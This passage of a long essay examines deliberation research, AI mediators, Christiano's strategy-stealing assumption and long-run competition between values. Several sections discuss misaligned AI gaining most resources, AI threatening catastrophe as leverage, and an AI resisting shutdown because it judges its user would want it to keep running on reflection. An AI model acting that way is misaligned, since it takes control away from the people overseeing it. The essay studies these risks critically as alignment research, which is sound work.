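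The discussions made people more extreme, even in the opinions they gave anonymously afterwards. Boulder's groups moved further left on the whole, and those in Colorado Springs moved further right. Disagreement within the groups shrank, and the two cities' views moved further apart.

This is called group polarisation, and it has two usual explanations. One is that people adjust their views to keep up with the group. The other is that a person who mildly favours the treaty hears five new reasons to support it and none to oppose it. It is fairly sensible for her to become more confident in response, but she would be mistaken to forget that she has heard a biased sample.

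The results from Dallas and Colorado are compatible, because the organisers in Dallas mixed the parties, supplied arguments on both sides and asked for no group decision. Mixing may not be necessary to prevent polarisation. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, grouped Finns who agreed about immigration, but gave them balanced information, a facilitator and rules for discussion. The groups did not polarise, and members who initially opposed immigration became more favourable to it.

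In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a broader explanation of why one-sided discussion fails. They argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. That would explain why we examine other people's arguments much more critically than our own.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others, reports an experiment that illustrates this point. Participants answered reasoning problems and gave their reasons. Later the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as though another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument.

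Groups can also do much better than individuals. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards. About one in ten students solved it alone, while about three-quarters of groups solved it. But a student who solves the puzzle can demonstrate the answer to the others, and nobody can demonstrate the moral status of a foetus in that way. Critics in a moral discussion can still expose contradictions and false facts, but it is much less clear whether that is enough to bring a group closer to the truth.

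These findings mostly support the view that disagreement keeps deliberation sound, rather than Wei Dai's view that competition does. A critic can find a flaw in an argument without taking anything from the person who made it. Even if Alice's and Bob's acres are secure, Bob can tell Alice that her forest will dry up the village well, and she can be embarrassed into checking. Habermas wanted this kind of contest, and described good argument as a "ritualized competition for the better arguments".

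In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more and better ideas than someone asked to play devil's advocate. Selecting members at random helps, since a varied population will usually include some real dissenters, but it can't supply a view that nobody in the population yet holds.

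### AI as a mediator

Good facilitators are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of their work. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

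In one experiment, participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked the mediator at random from the participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the system could do better than a professional. Groups were less divided after using the system, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms while keeping the majority's position.

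The system ran on a model that is several generations old, and current models could probably draft better statements. The larger limitation, which a better model would not fix, is that participants never spoke to each other. They had no chance to find, as the voters in Dallas did, that they liked someone from the other party. A statement can also win wide approval by being vague about the point in dispute.

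More recent work suggests that people may not want such a mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about deliberation run with AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion than those who read about the same tasks done by humans. They were judging a description, and experience might change their minds. But their reluctance is a problem for an assembly meant to represent everyone, because people who distrust AI would be the most likely to stay at home.

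An AI mediator does not have to win elections, but the company that trains it has its own interests. A system that can find words people will accept might also be able to use persuasion to move them towards a view they would otherwise have rejected.

### Pressures that remain

Somebody has to choose the question that even a well-run assembly discusses. The Irish parliament decided that the citizens' assembly would discuss abortion. Members could alter the ballot paper, but they could not choose to discuss housing instead. A government that cannot influence an assembly's answers may still keep awkward subjects off its agenda.

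Choosing experts is more delicate. After the Irish votes, the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned even the pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The losing side has a reason to say this, but it could still be right. Counting the speakers on each side would not settle the question. Organisers usually seek balance between views that already have organised supporters. In Britain in 1750, a panel balanced in that way might have compared methods of running the slave trade without hearing from anyone who wanted to end it.

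Members' social status also affects the discussion. *Social Status in Jury Deliberations*, a 1950s study by Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues, found that men and people in higher-ranking jobs spoke more in mock juries and had more influence. Voting rules can make this inequality better or worse. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012), found that women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority, but that the gap closed when the decision had to be unanimous. Even with a secret ballot, which protects a shy member's vote, the group misses any arguments she didn't voice.

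Finally, someone has to act on the result. Habermas (1998) admitted that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action". In Ireland, parliament had to call a referendum and voters had to approve the change. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then immediately rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. Businesses that could not take part in the convention could lobby ministers after it ended.

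Giving assemblies the final word would close that route, but it would also give rich and powerful groups good reason to find out who the members were and what they wanted. Hardly anyone would bother to bribe or threaten 99 people whose advice the government can ignore. Assemblies may therefore be calm partly because their members have so little power. Juries show that calm and power can be combined to some extent, since they can send people to prison and are usually left alone. But courts manage this partly by keeping juries small, brief and closed, and by giving them one case to decide.

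## Could AI representatives compete while people deliberate?

Christiano hoped that each person could eventually have an AI that competed on their behalf, so that nobody had to choose between thinking carefully and keeping up. The arrangement would resemble a jury, which can spend two weeks on one case because other people keep the shops open and the streets safe, but it would cover everyone and last much longer.

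### How the arrangement would work

Alice first hands her savings and land to an AI and tells it, roughly, to make money and keep her in control of it. The AI must be intent-aligned and about as capable as the ones her rivals use. Alice must also start with some assets, because otherwise even a loyal AI would have nothing to invest for her.

The AI then earns money, guards her property and makes deals with Bob's AI. This works only if serving Alice doesn't make it much worse at these tasks than an AI that serves someone else, or nobody. Eventually her own work would be such a small part of the total that she could stop competing.

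While Alice thinks, her AI has to keep her safe and prevent the contest from steering her conclusions. She also needs time, because people think more slowly than computers. In the comments on the 2021 essay, Christiano said he had been imagining ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but that this might not be realistic. He guessed that people would first reach quick agreements to stop slow deliberators from falling too far behind. Alice would then depend on those agreements as well as on her AI's skill.

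Finally, Alice decides what she wants and the AI spends her influence accordingly. For this to work, her influence must still be flexible, the AI must still obey her, and she must be able to take charge again. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making after losing it to AI, which would require keeping up the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The same probably applies to individuals. If Alice hasn't read a contract in thirty years, she may own a great deal but have little idea how to direct it.

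Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would delegate more than this. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should give AI systems most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The systems would reflect on philosophical questions and change their values as a result. Christiano expected people to hand over that kind of responsibility someday, but not as soon as they could build AI. In his arrangement, the AI manages Alice's influence while she works out what to use it for.

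### Copying a rival's strategy

The arrangement depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of people can match whatever an equally large rival does to gain influence. Christiano introduced it in September 2019 with an example in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. He asked whether humans could expect to decide how at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources are eventually used.

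To see why they might, suppose the humans are split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 competitors are in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total influence. The humans can therefore expect 99% between them.

Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, who had worked out the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total, and no share is negative. Taylor's result applies to symmetric games, in which swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. She proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99 per cent of the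 players can expect at least 99 per cent of the total.

In the proof, the humans copy the AI's strategy. If 100 equal teams of prospectors are looking for gold, and one of them is the AI's, that team might go to the north hill with a probability of 70 per cent and the south hill with a probability of 30 per cent. Each human team then chooses independently with the same odds. The humans don't need to know where the gold is, because every team has the same expected share wherever it is. The AI's team therefore can't expect more than a hundredth of the gold.

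The guarantee is weaker when the number of players on the human side isn't a whole multiple of the number on the AI's. If humans have 60 per cent of the players and the AI has 40 per cent, the humans can form only one full copy of the AI's coalition, with a fifth of all the players left over. The theorem then guarantees them only half the total, rather than 60 per cent. A commenter on Taylor's post found that this limit does apply in some games, where even a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

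Minorities get no such guarantee. Taylor also proved that in some symmetric games any majority can take almost everything. Suppose each player picks one of a million numbers, and those who pick the most popular number share a prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will nearly always keep the whole prize. The theorem may protect humanity from a small faction of AI systems, but Alice on her own is a tiny minority, so it doesn't protect her if everyone else combines against her.

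Copying an AI's plan can also fail when the team copying it starts from a different position. If the AI's team starts west of a river, "walk east to the water" is no use to a team on the east bank. That team has to copy the way the AI turned its position into a plan, and Taylor didn't think it was obvious how to do so. Christiano likewise imagined Alice's AI searching for good plans in the same way as a rival, rather than repeating the rival's moves. He thought this would work best for gathering resources, where only the bank account receiving the money has to change. It might not work for manoeuvres in a parliament whose obscure rules favour one set of values.

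Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on. In an informal poll attached to his post, 18 of 23 respondents gave that claim a less than even chance. They were a small, self-selected group, but Christiano had given them many reasons for doubt.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano listed these possible failures:

1. People may learn to build powerful AI before they learn to align it.
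2. Later generations may not share the values of those who came before them.
3. Institutions may pursue agendas of their own, and some agendas may make an institution stronger than others do.
4. Humans are easy to hurt, which gives their rivals something to attack.
5. A rival can redirect an AI that follows Alice's wishes by changing what she wishes.
6. Some values may be easier to argue for than others.
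7. Some values may give their holders an advantage in bargaining, for example by letting them make threats that others can't copy.
8. A group that doesn't much mind a catastrophe can take risks that others won't.
9. Groups with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
10. Our civilisation might be inside a simulation, in which case the best ways to gain influence could be very strange.
11. People want things other than long-run influence, and they spend resources on them.

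### Misaligned AI

Christiano thought the first of these was the most important. If every powerful AI that people know how to build would try to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is an excellent strategy for somebody who wants paperclips, and one that people with other goals can't copy. Partial success could leave a smaller version of the same problem. If Alice's AI is safe because it acts cautiously and waits for her approval, it may lose to one that does neither.

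Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that humans who had solved alignment, controlled 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least that much. He was less sure how humans would reach that position. He worried most about people deploying AI without having solved alignment, in which case he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. The symmetry argument shows how humans could keep a large lead, so it gives little reassurance about cases where they have already lost it.

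Agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars, but recent research gives little reason to trust them with decades of unsupervised work. Since developers can't make perfectly aligned models, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a user could do well with several that are misaligned in different ways. It finds that competition among the agents can substitute for alignment if the user's goals are close to a weighted mixture of the agents' goals. Alice might manage with one adviser that gives too much weight to profit and another that gives too much weight to safety. If every adviser were biased towards the same supplier, no mixture of their goals would match hers. Bentham's Bulldog, writing in June 2026, also treated alignment and testing as conditions to meet before any handover.

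### Companies and governments would have AI too

Alice and Bob would have to compete with organisations as well as with each other. Christiano worried that if organisations do best by chasing short-term measures, society could end up pursuing a generalised version of those measures, whatever its members want. This worried him less than AI alignment, because he thought institutions were currently much weaker than people in the relevant sense. A company with 10,000 staff may be much smarter than any one of them, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. If it behaves antisocially, that is usually because influential people want it to make more money. Bureaucracies can seem to serve nobody, but he thought they were bad at defending themselves and acquiring resources.

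*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues for more concern. Gradual disempowerment is the process by which people might lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work that companies and states now need them to do. Companies currently rely on human thinking, so if Alice sues one, she might outwit its lawyers even if they are better than hers. Once both sides use AI, the company can pay for a stronger model and far more computing time, and Alice's cheap assistant will probably lose. Even if all the models were equally good, the company's could share information and follow one plan, while a million citizens' representatives would each follow a different plan.

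This also weakens Christiano's reassurance about wages, because wages pass influence from companies to ordinary people only while companies need workers. Dividends might still do so, but many people own no shares.

The post still recommends personal representatives as a marginal help, alongside a state committed to empowering its citizens. A commenter replied that representatives whose users share some values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantages. Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI systems bargain with each other could help settle this. The post's author had begun some, but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

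### Fragility, coordination and spending

An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people need to live. Alice's AI can't make the same threat in return, because a plague wouldn't hurt the other AI. Christiano pointed out that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could damage. But Alice's AI also has to protect Alice, because "do what Alice wants" is a simple goal only while she is around to say what she wants. Its rival can use those resources to expand instead.

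Christiano considered the extreme remedy of putting people in cold storage and reviving them when the danger had passed. He thought it workable, though most people would hate a world that made it necessary, and he didn't expect to see one. It would also change the proposal, because Alice couldn't deliberate while frozen. She would be back to competing first and deliberating later, although the competition wouldn't have changed her.

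The symmetry argument requires the members of each human group to work together as well as the AI's side does, though the 99 groups don't have to cooperate with each other. If the AI's side consists of a thousand copies of one program with one goal, they can divide up the work without haggling over the proceeds or worrying about who will cheat. A thousand people may disagree about what the proceeds are for, which would make it harder for them to work together.

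Christiano expected groups with diverse preferences to eventually approach efficient agreements, because until they do, there are changes that everyone would prefer. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could turn out to be hard. Neighbours who all want a drain may go without one for years because they can't agree on how to split the bill. AI representatives might be good at finding deals that benefit everyone, but they would still have to divide the gains among people who each want more.

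The last failure on the list needs no malice or quarrelling, only people who care about the present. Suppose again that an unaligned AI has 1 per cent of resources and humans have 99 per cent. The AI invests everything in future influence. Humans invest a tenth and spend the rest on homes, holidays and their children's schools. The AI has then invested 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI's share of invested influence is

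1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

That is nine times its share of resources, although nobody has stolen anything or made a business mistake. Christiano suggested dealing with this by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. The AI then gains a one-time advantage, after which humans can match its growth. This seems right if people set aside a tenth and leave it alone, but if they keep drawing on it, the AI's share will keep rising. Power-maximising values would have the greatest advantage of this kind, a problem Joe Carlsmith took up in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*.

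Wei Dai found Christiano's answer "too glib" because people might decide, after careful thought, that they should have cared much more about the long term. By then, even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of the universe's potential value.

### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai saw the spending problem as an example of a more general problem. People make many kinds of mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and an AI that works for them has to either respect or override those mistakes. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Alice would want anything that controlled her savings to be corrigible. But suppose she tells her AI not to buy a strip of land beside the only road to town, because she can't see why it matters. If the AI obeys, it will fall behind a rival that buys the strip and charges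 a toll.

Wei Dai concluded that respecting a user's short-term preferences is fundamentally in tension with competing successfully over the long term. He compared the user to Alice, who is playing chess against a superhuman AI. Alice can see that her opponent is getting the better squares, but she doesn't know what to do about it. Her only hope is to hand every move to her own AI, which plays directly to win, whatever she thinks of its moves. Until someone explained how an AI could be both corrigible and competitive, Dai thought it unjustified to assume that strategy-stealing would succeed.

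Christiano replied that he meant something broader by short-term preferences. Alice would tell her AI to acquire influence that she could use later, rather than tell it to start a car company because she had heard they were profitable. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using the term narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

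Christiano answered that the narrow systems were steps in building a more capable AI, and that he cared about preferences on reflection. These are roughly what Alice would want if she thought the matter through properly. She may not be able to tell whether she controls a complicated business, so an AI that relied on her present impression could keep her happy while she lost control. By this standard, the AI should buy the strip of land, because Alice would want it to if she understood about the road.

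This answer makes the AI more competitive, but also harder to correct. Suppose Alice tries to turn the AI off, but it believes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Wei Dai pointed out that it might then resist her, which corrigibility was originally meant to prevent. The AI could also be wrong about where her reflection would lead. Christiano agreed that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of the competitive disadvantage that relying on preferences on reflection was meant to remove.

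Another difficulty for decoupling is that Alice's AI has to act on what she would want after reflection while she is still reflecting. This isn't much of a problem if the AI only has to predict that she will want money, safety and control, since she will probably want those whether she ends up favouring forests or monuments. Christiano's reply works well for such cases, but less well when a way of gaining influence raises a moral question of its own. For example, the most profitable use of Alice's land might be a factory farm, and she may not have decided how much animals matter. Her AI can't put that question off until she finishes deliberating, because by then the animals will have suffered. Wei Dai gave a more exotic example, in which the best strategy for gaining resources involves running huge numbers of computer processes that suffer.

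### When the user's intent is undefined

Alice could at least work out her view about farm animals with some effort. But one commenter on the 2021 essay argued that what a user intends may not be well defined at all in a sufficiently weird situation. Suppose Bob's AI offers to settle a dispute by making a computer copy of each owner and letting the two copies negotiate. Alice has never asked herself whether a copy of her could make promises on her behalf, or whether deleting it afterwards would be a kind of killing. Her AI can't infer her wishes with any confidence, because she hasn't formed any. She would have to deliberate to form them, and Bob's AI would have chosen the subject and the deadline.

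The commenter expected competition to keep producing cases like this. Rivals gain an advantage by surprising each other, and one way to do that is to try something the other side has no concept of. New technology also keeps raising questions about what people want. The commenter thought all this would quickly overwhelm people and draw them back into the conflict unless there were strong limits on it.

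Alice's AI could refuse any offer she hasn't thought about. If such offers are rare, she loses little and can go on thinking about forests, but if they come every week, she will fall behind an owner who lets an AI accept anything profitable. The AI could instead interrupt her with one narrow question at a time, but her answers would gradually bias her later deliberation. After she had approved three copies of herself for three minor disputes, she would find it difficult to decide with an open mind whether copies are people.

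It would help if rivals agreed not to use methods their owners couldn't understand. Christiano wanted people to be isolated from the incomprehensible while they deliberated. A ban on copying people, for instance, would still leave their AI systems free to trade and build. But such a ban is a partial pause in competition, and people would have to negotiate and enforce it, which is the kind of difficulty decoupling was meant to avoid.

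## Would competition still favour some values over others in the long run?

Suppose Alice gets all the protection she needs. Her AI guards her land, its rivals have agreed to leave her alone, and she takes thirty years to decide that the land should be forest. People with other values may still have been growing richer slightly faster the whole time. If this went on for long enough, they would own nearly everything, and her conclusion would hardly matter. Writers on the distant future were arguing about this kind of selection long before Christiano's essay, and they still disagree about whether it would ever stop.

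### Early arguments about evolution and space

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the idea that evolution tends to produce better forms of life. He imagined people who live as software and can hire any mental skill they need. Someone who rarely does arithmetic could delete that skill and pay a specialist program instead. If people keep replacing parts of themselves with cheaper services, eventually nobody may be left who feels anything, even though the economy is busier and its technology better than ever. In another scenario, people remain conscious but no longer enjoy themselves, because those who made time for music and jokes lost out to those who only worked.

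Music and jokes may exist because they are useful: they show off a quick mind, and it is hard to fake being funny. Bostrom's answer was that future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their quality. For example, a program that can let a buyer inspect its code doesn't need to be charming. He concluded that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating the kinds of beings we care about.

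In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found a similar pressure in a model of space colonisation. Colonists send probes to a star and use its resources to build more probes, which they launch towards other stars. Colonists want different things, and each colony makes its own decisions. An empty star belongs to whoever gets there first, since nobody can enforce a claim to it from far away.

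Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 probes, of which ten survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could travel faster and lose more probes. Even if only one probe in 1,000 survived, each of their colonies would still replace itself, and they would reach the next stars first. So the front speeds up until each colony has, on average, one surviving successor and can't go any faster without dying out. By then, the colonists are using up a star's resources to gain a single new star.

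The colonists at the front will be descendants of whoever kept up the highest speed, so the argument doesn't depend on what the first colonists wanted. It does depend on enough time, enough variety and no effective property rights. Hanson acknowledged that other assumptions would also be reasonable.

On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long but said that someone would need to work out a model. They also discussed whether colonists could agree to slow down. Hanson thought the hardest part would be catching cheats, since overtaking colonists who had slipped ahead would get roughly exponentially harder as their lead grew. Other colonists nearby would have to do the policing, and they would be tempted to cheat too. Hanson (2008) later wrote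 that the kind of descendants who prevail will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

In his blog post *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson applied the same reasoning to firms and individuals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can be fairly sure of surviving the next year, but is much less likely to stay profitable for decades. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't even need to eat. He complained that people who claim to take a long view mostly discuss what they want, when they should be thinking more than anyone else about what competition will allow.

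### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation. If *x* is the share of all resources that belongs to people with a particular value, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*g* − *ḡ*),

where *g* is the rate at which their resources grow and *ḡ* is the average growth rate of everyone's resources, weighted by how much each group has. A value whose holders grow faster than average gains share, and one whose holders grow more slowly loses it. Fast growth is no protection if everyone else grows faster still.

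Suppose that people who want monuments start with 1 per cent of resources and everyone else has 99 per cent. In each period the monument builders' resources grow 1 per cent more than other people's, so the ratio between the two is multiplied by 1.01. To reach half of the total, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a 99-fold increase, and

ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462 periods.

The monument builders have half after 462 periods. If a period is a year, that is about as long as the time since Shakespeare was born. If it is a 25-year generation, it is about as long as people have farmed. The change would be hard to notice for most of that time. After 231 periods, the monument builders still have only 9 per cent. They have 99 per cent after 924.

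The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that people keep their values and pass them on. But others might copy the monument builders' methods, or the builders' children might prefer forests. Selection can favour some values over others in the long run only if the difference in growth lasts.

For the same reason, a single loss is very different from a small loss repeated every period. In the table, Alice and Bob start with equal resources. In one case, Alice loses 10 per cent of her resources at the beginning, and then they grow as fast as Bob's. In the other, she loses nothing at the beginning, but Bob's resources grow 1 per cent more than hers in every period.

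| Periods | Alice's share after a single 10% loss | Alice's share with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 47.4% | 27.0% |
| 500 | 47.4% | 0.7% |

Alice could easily accept the single loss if it gave her time to think. The slower growth would eventually ruin her, even though it looks harmless at first. Whether careful people can survive competition therefore depends on which of their losses recur, and for how long.

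The second question may have a definite answer in space, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The researcher Carl Shulman used this to argue that competition would put good values at very little disadvantage. He compared two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

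The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until there is nothing left to claim. Their probes would only have to carry an extra instruction to create those lives later. A probe would already need engines, factories and vast amounts of navigational and technical data, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow it down by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than a few unlucky collisions would set them back. If empty space went on forever, even that difference would eventually decide the outcome, but the probes would run out of reachable galaxies first.

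Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians might have to waste a lot of resources on speed early in the race, as in Hanson's model. But they would stop once there were few stars left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones. This takes great patience, which may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

The number of generations matters as well as the distance. *Space races* points out that colonists in Hanson's model travel short distances, which gives evolution many generations, while colonists who aim directly for distant galaxies would go through only a few. If each hop covers 100 light years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 1,000 generations. A group that starts with 1 per cent of resources and has a 1 per cent advantage in each generation would hold more than 99 per cent after 1,000 generations, but only 1.1 per cent after ten.

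### The cost of keeping your values

Shulman's argument assumes that the probes still want happy people when they arrive. A 2022 LessWrong essay questions that assumption, and with it the idea that values will eventually become independent of competition. It describes three ways AI might develop. A single AI might improve itself until it could shape the future according to one fixed goal. Many AI systems might build successors that shared their values perfectly, so that the mix of values never changed again. Or they might be unable to, and values would keep changing, partly by chance and partly through competition. The essay gives the last possibility at least a 30 per cent chance and argues that people working on AI risk have neglected it.

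The essay's basic argument is that some values help their holders gain resources. Agents who like hard work, for example, will probably do better than agents who like lying in the sun. The usual counter-argument is the strategy-stealing assumption again: a sufficiently disciplined sun-lover can foresee this, work as hard as anyone now, and lie in the sun later. The essay replies that she has to make sure that she, or whoever succeeds her, will still want to lie in the sun by then. This takes some effort or resources, and it takes less for agents who don't much mind what their successors value.

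Suppose Alice's AI can replace itself with a better design every few years. Before each change, it spends 2 per cent of her resources checking that the new system will still serve her. Bob has told his AI to skip this check. If they start with equal resources and are otherwise equally successful, Alice's share of their combined resources will fall from a half to a third after 35 replacements. Competition here favours a willingness to build successors without checking them, which may not help Bob, since by then his AI's successors may no longer aim to build monuments.

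An AI that didn't care at all what came after it wouldn't do well either, because it might build successors that were cautious or had no wish to grow. According to the essay, competition is therefore likely to favour agents whose successors resemble them to some degree, but not as closely as possible. The essay's analogy is to countries whose colonies broke away and became powerful. Those countries lost control, but their languages and laws spread further than if they had founded only colonies they were sure of keeping.

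One objection is that a future AI might keep its goals in a separate component, so that engineers could improve everything else without changing them. The essay replies that today's powerful systems aren't built like that, and that preserving a component labelled "goals" doesn't guarantee that the system will keep pursuing them. The reply seems right about redesigns. The instruction "look after Alice" could survive a thousand upgrades word for word, while the rest of the system came to treat a recording of Alice as Alice. The reply is less convincing about plain copying. As Shulman noted, computers can compare copies and correct errors, so substantive mutations should be far rarer than in living things. A civilisation that copied one good design a billion times would have to check that design only once.

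A lot depends on how long agents would keep inventing new kinds of minds. If technology eventually stops improving, Alice has to make only a limited number of checks, and her loss is more like the one-off loss in the table. If better designs keep arriving, she loses something each time. The essay speculates that recklessness is most advantageous near new frontiers, such as space or a new way of building minds, where there are unclaimed resources to seize and successors are hardest to check.

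Another objection appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, there could be a highly competitive AI that wanted forests. The essay accepts this but replies that such an AI might still be harder to build, or might find it harder to design successors. This reply is sound, because the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and these difficulties would affect which ones are selected.

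The essay is weaker on the possibility of a single world power that forbids further competition. It argues that parts of such a power would still compete with each other, and that if the power suppressed this competition completely, it might decay and collapse. But departments competing for a budget differ from firms competing to survive, because whoever sets the budget can decide what to reward. A hospital can give more money to the ward whose patients recover, even if another ward is better at office politics. A world power also has no outside rival to exploit its decay. The essay argues more convincingly that the power might lose control of colonists who leave at close to the speed of light, which is the enforcement problem Hanson described in 1998.

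If the essay is right overall, Christiano's arrangement fails in its most ambitious form. An AI competing on Alice's behalf would have to redesign itself repeatedly, against rivals doing the same, and still want what she wants at the end. But the essay argues that people can still influence the long run, because even fierce competition can have many stable outcomes. Animals have been competing for hundreds of millions of years, and we still carry many accidental features of our distant ancestors. A commenter on Hanson's post had suggested instead that a highly competitive world ends up in much the same state whatever people do now, so it makes sense to concentrate on less competitive worlds. The essay recommends trying to build AI systems that we would be glad to see flourish for their own sake, much as parents hope to raise good children without controlling what they do as adults.

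### Values with a built-in disadvantage

In his July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked what part of the problem would remain after people had solved the easier parts. He distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the labour, the parent's concern directs it, and the children are what she values. Carlsmith expects biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Human values might still not lose, because AI systems could do work directed by those values. He admitted that this picture is strange, and that it isn't obvious that goals can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue them.

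He also distinguished two kinds of disadvantage. Getting an AI to pursue a particular goal may take extra resources, which alignment research tries to reduce. But some goals would put their holders at a disadvantage even if giving them to an AI took no extra resources. If Alice thinks lying is wrong, a perfectly aligned AI won't lie for her, and she will lose some deals to Bob, who doesn't mind lying.

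Carlsmith thinks people often confuse this kind of disadvantage with contests that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, two countries may each build a thousand missiles when both would rather have built ten and spent the rest of the money on something else. Hanson's colonists may be in a similar position if they all have other uses for the stars and burn them only to keep up. An agreement can help in these cases because everyone would prefer a different outcome. It may be hard to enforce, but Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help.

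No such agreement is possible with someone who wants the waste. Carlsmith's main example is the "locust", which has power-maximising values and wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips would be glad to stop burning galaxies for speed, since it can't make the burned ones into paperclips. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner and have no reason to regret it. Shulman's Eudaimonians would then have to burn as much as the locust or fall behind.

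This may overstate how hard locusts would be to deal with. A locust that wants to consume as much as possible in total has some reason to accept a border if it would use up more resources by fighting than it could gain. But it can't accept an agreement that everyone should grow more slowly. A locust that cares only about speed, or that loves weapons for their own sake, would be harder to deal with.

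Carlsmith conceded during questions that his argument is a little unfair. To show that good values might lose, he can pick the most awkward rival from all possible values, even if nobody ever holds it. He also doubted that there is a single ranking of competitiveness, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. But he thinks there would be some pressure towards locusts even if none existed at the start. People who come to love money for itself will often end up with more of it than people who want it for their children's schooling, because they never have a reason to stop accumulating it and pay the fees. The same would be true of states that came to love power.

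Fairly free and humane societies have done well lately, but Carlsmith noted that this record covers perhaps a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems, so it isn't enough to dismiss the worry. The same caution applies to the 2022 essay's claim that the success of less controlling societies is a sign that competition punishes excessive concern for stability.

### Whether colonists could defend what they hold

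How much harm locusts could do depends partly on whether war in space favours attackers or defenders. If defenders have the advantage, a civilisation could claim its galaxies, use a small share of its resources to protect them, and grow as slowly as it liked. Its neighbours' faster growth would no longer matter much, because they would have nothing left to take.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and therefore estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an attacker would have to use far more than whoever got there first. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* makes a similar case for wars between mature civilisations that each control a galaxy's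 energy. The attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain by colonising what was left. The exceptions are attackers who hate the defender enough to fight at a loss, and young civilisations that an experienced rival could destroy with few resources. Locusts have no special reason to fight at a loss, since doing so would leave them smaller.

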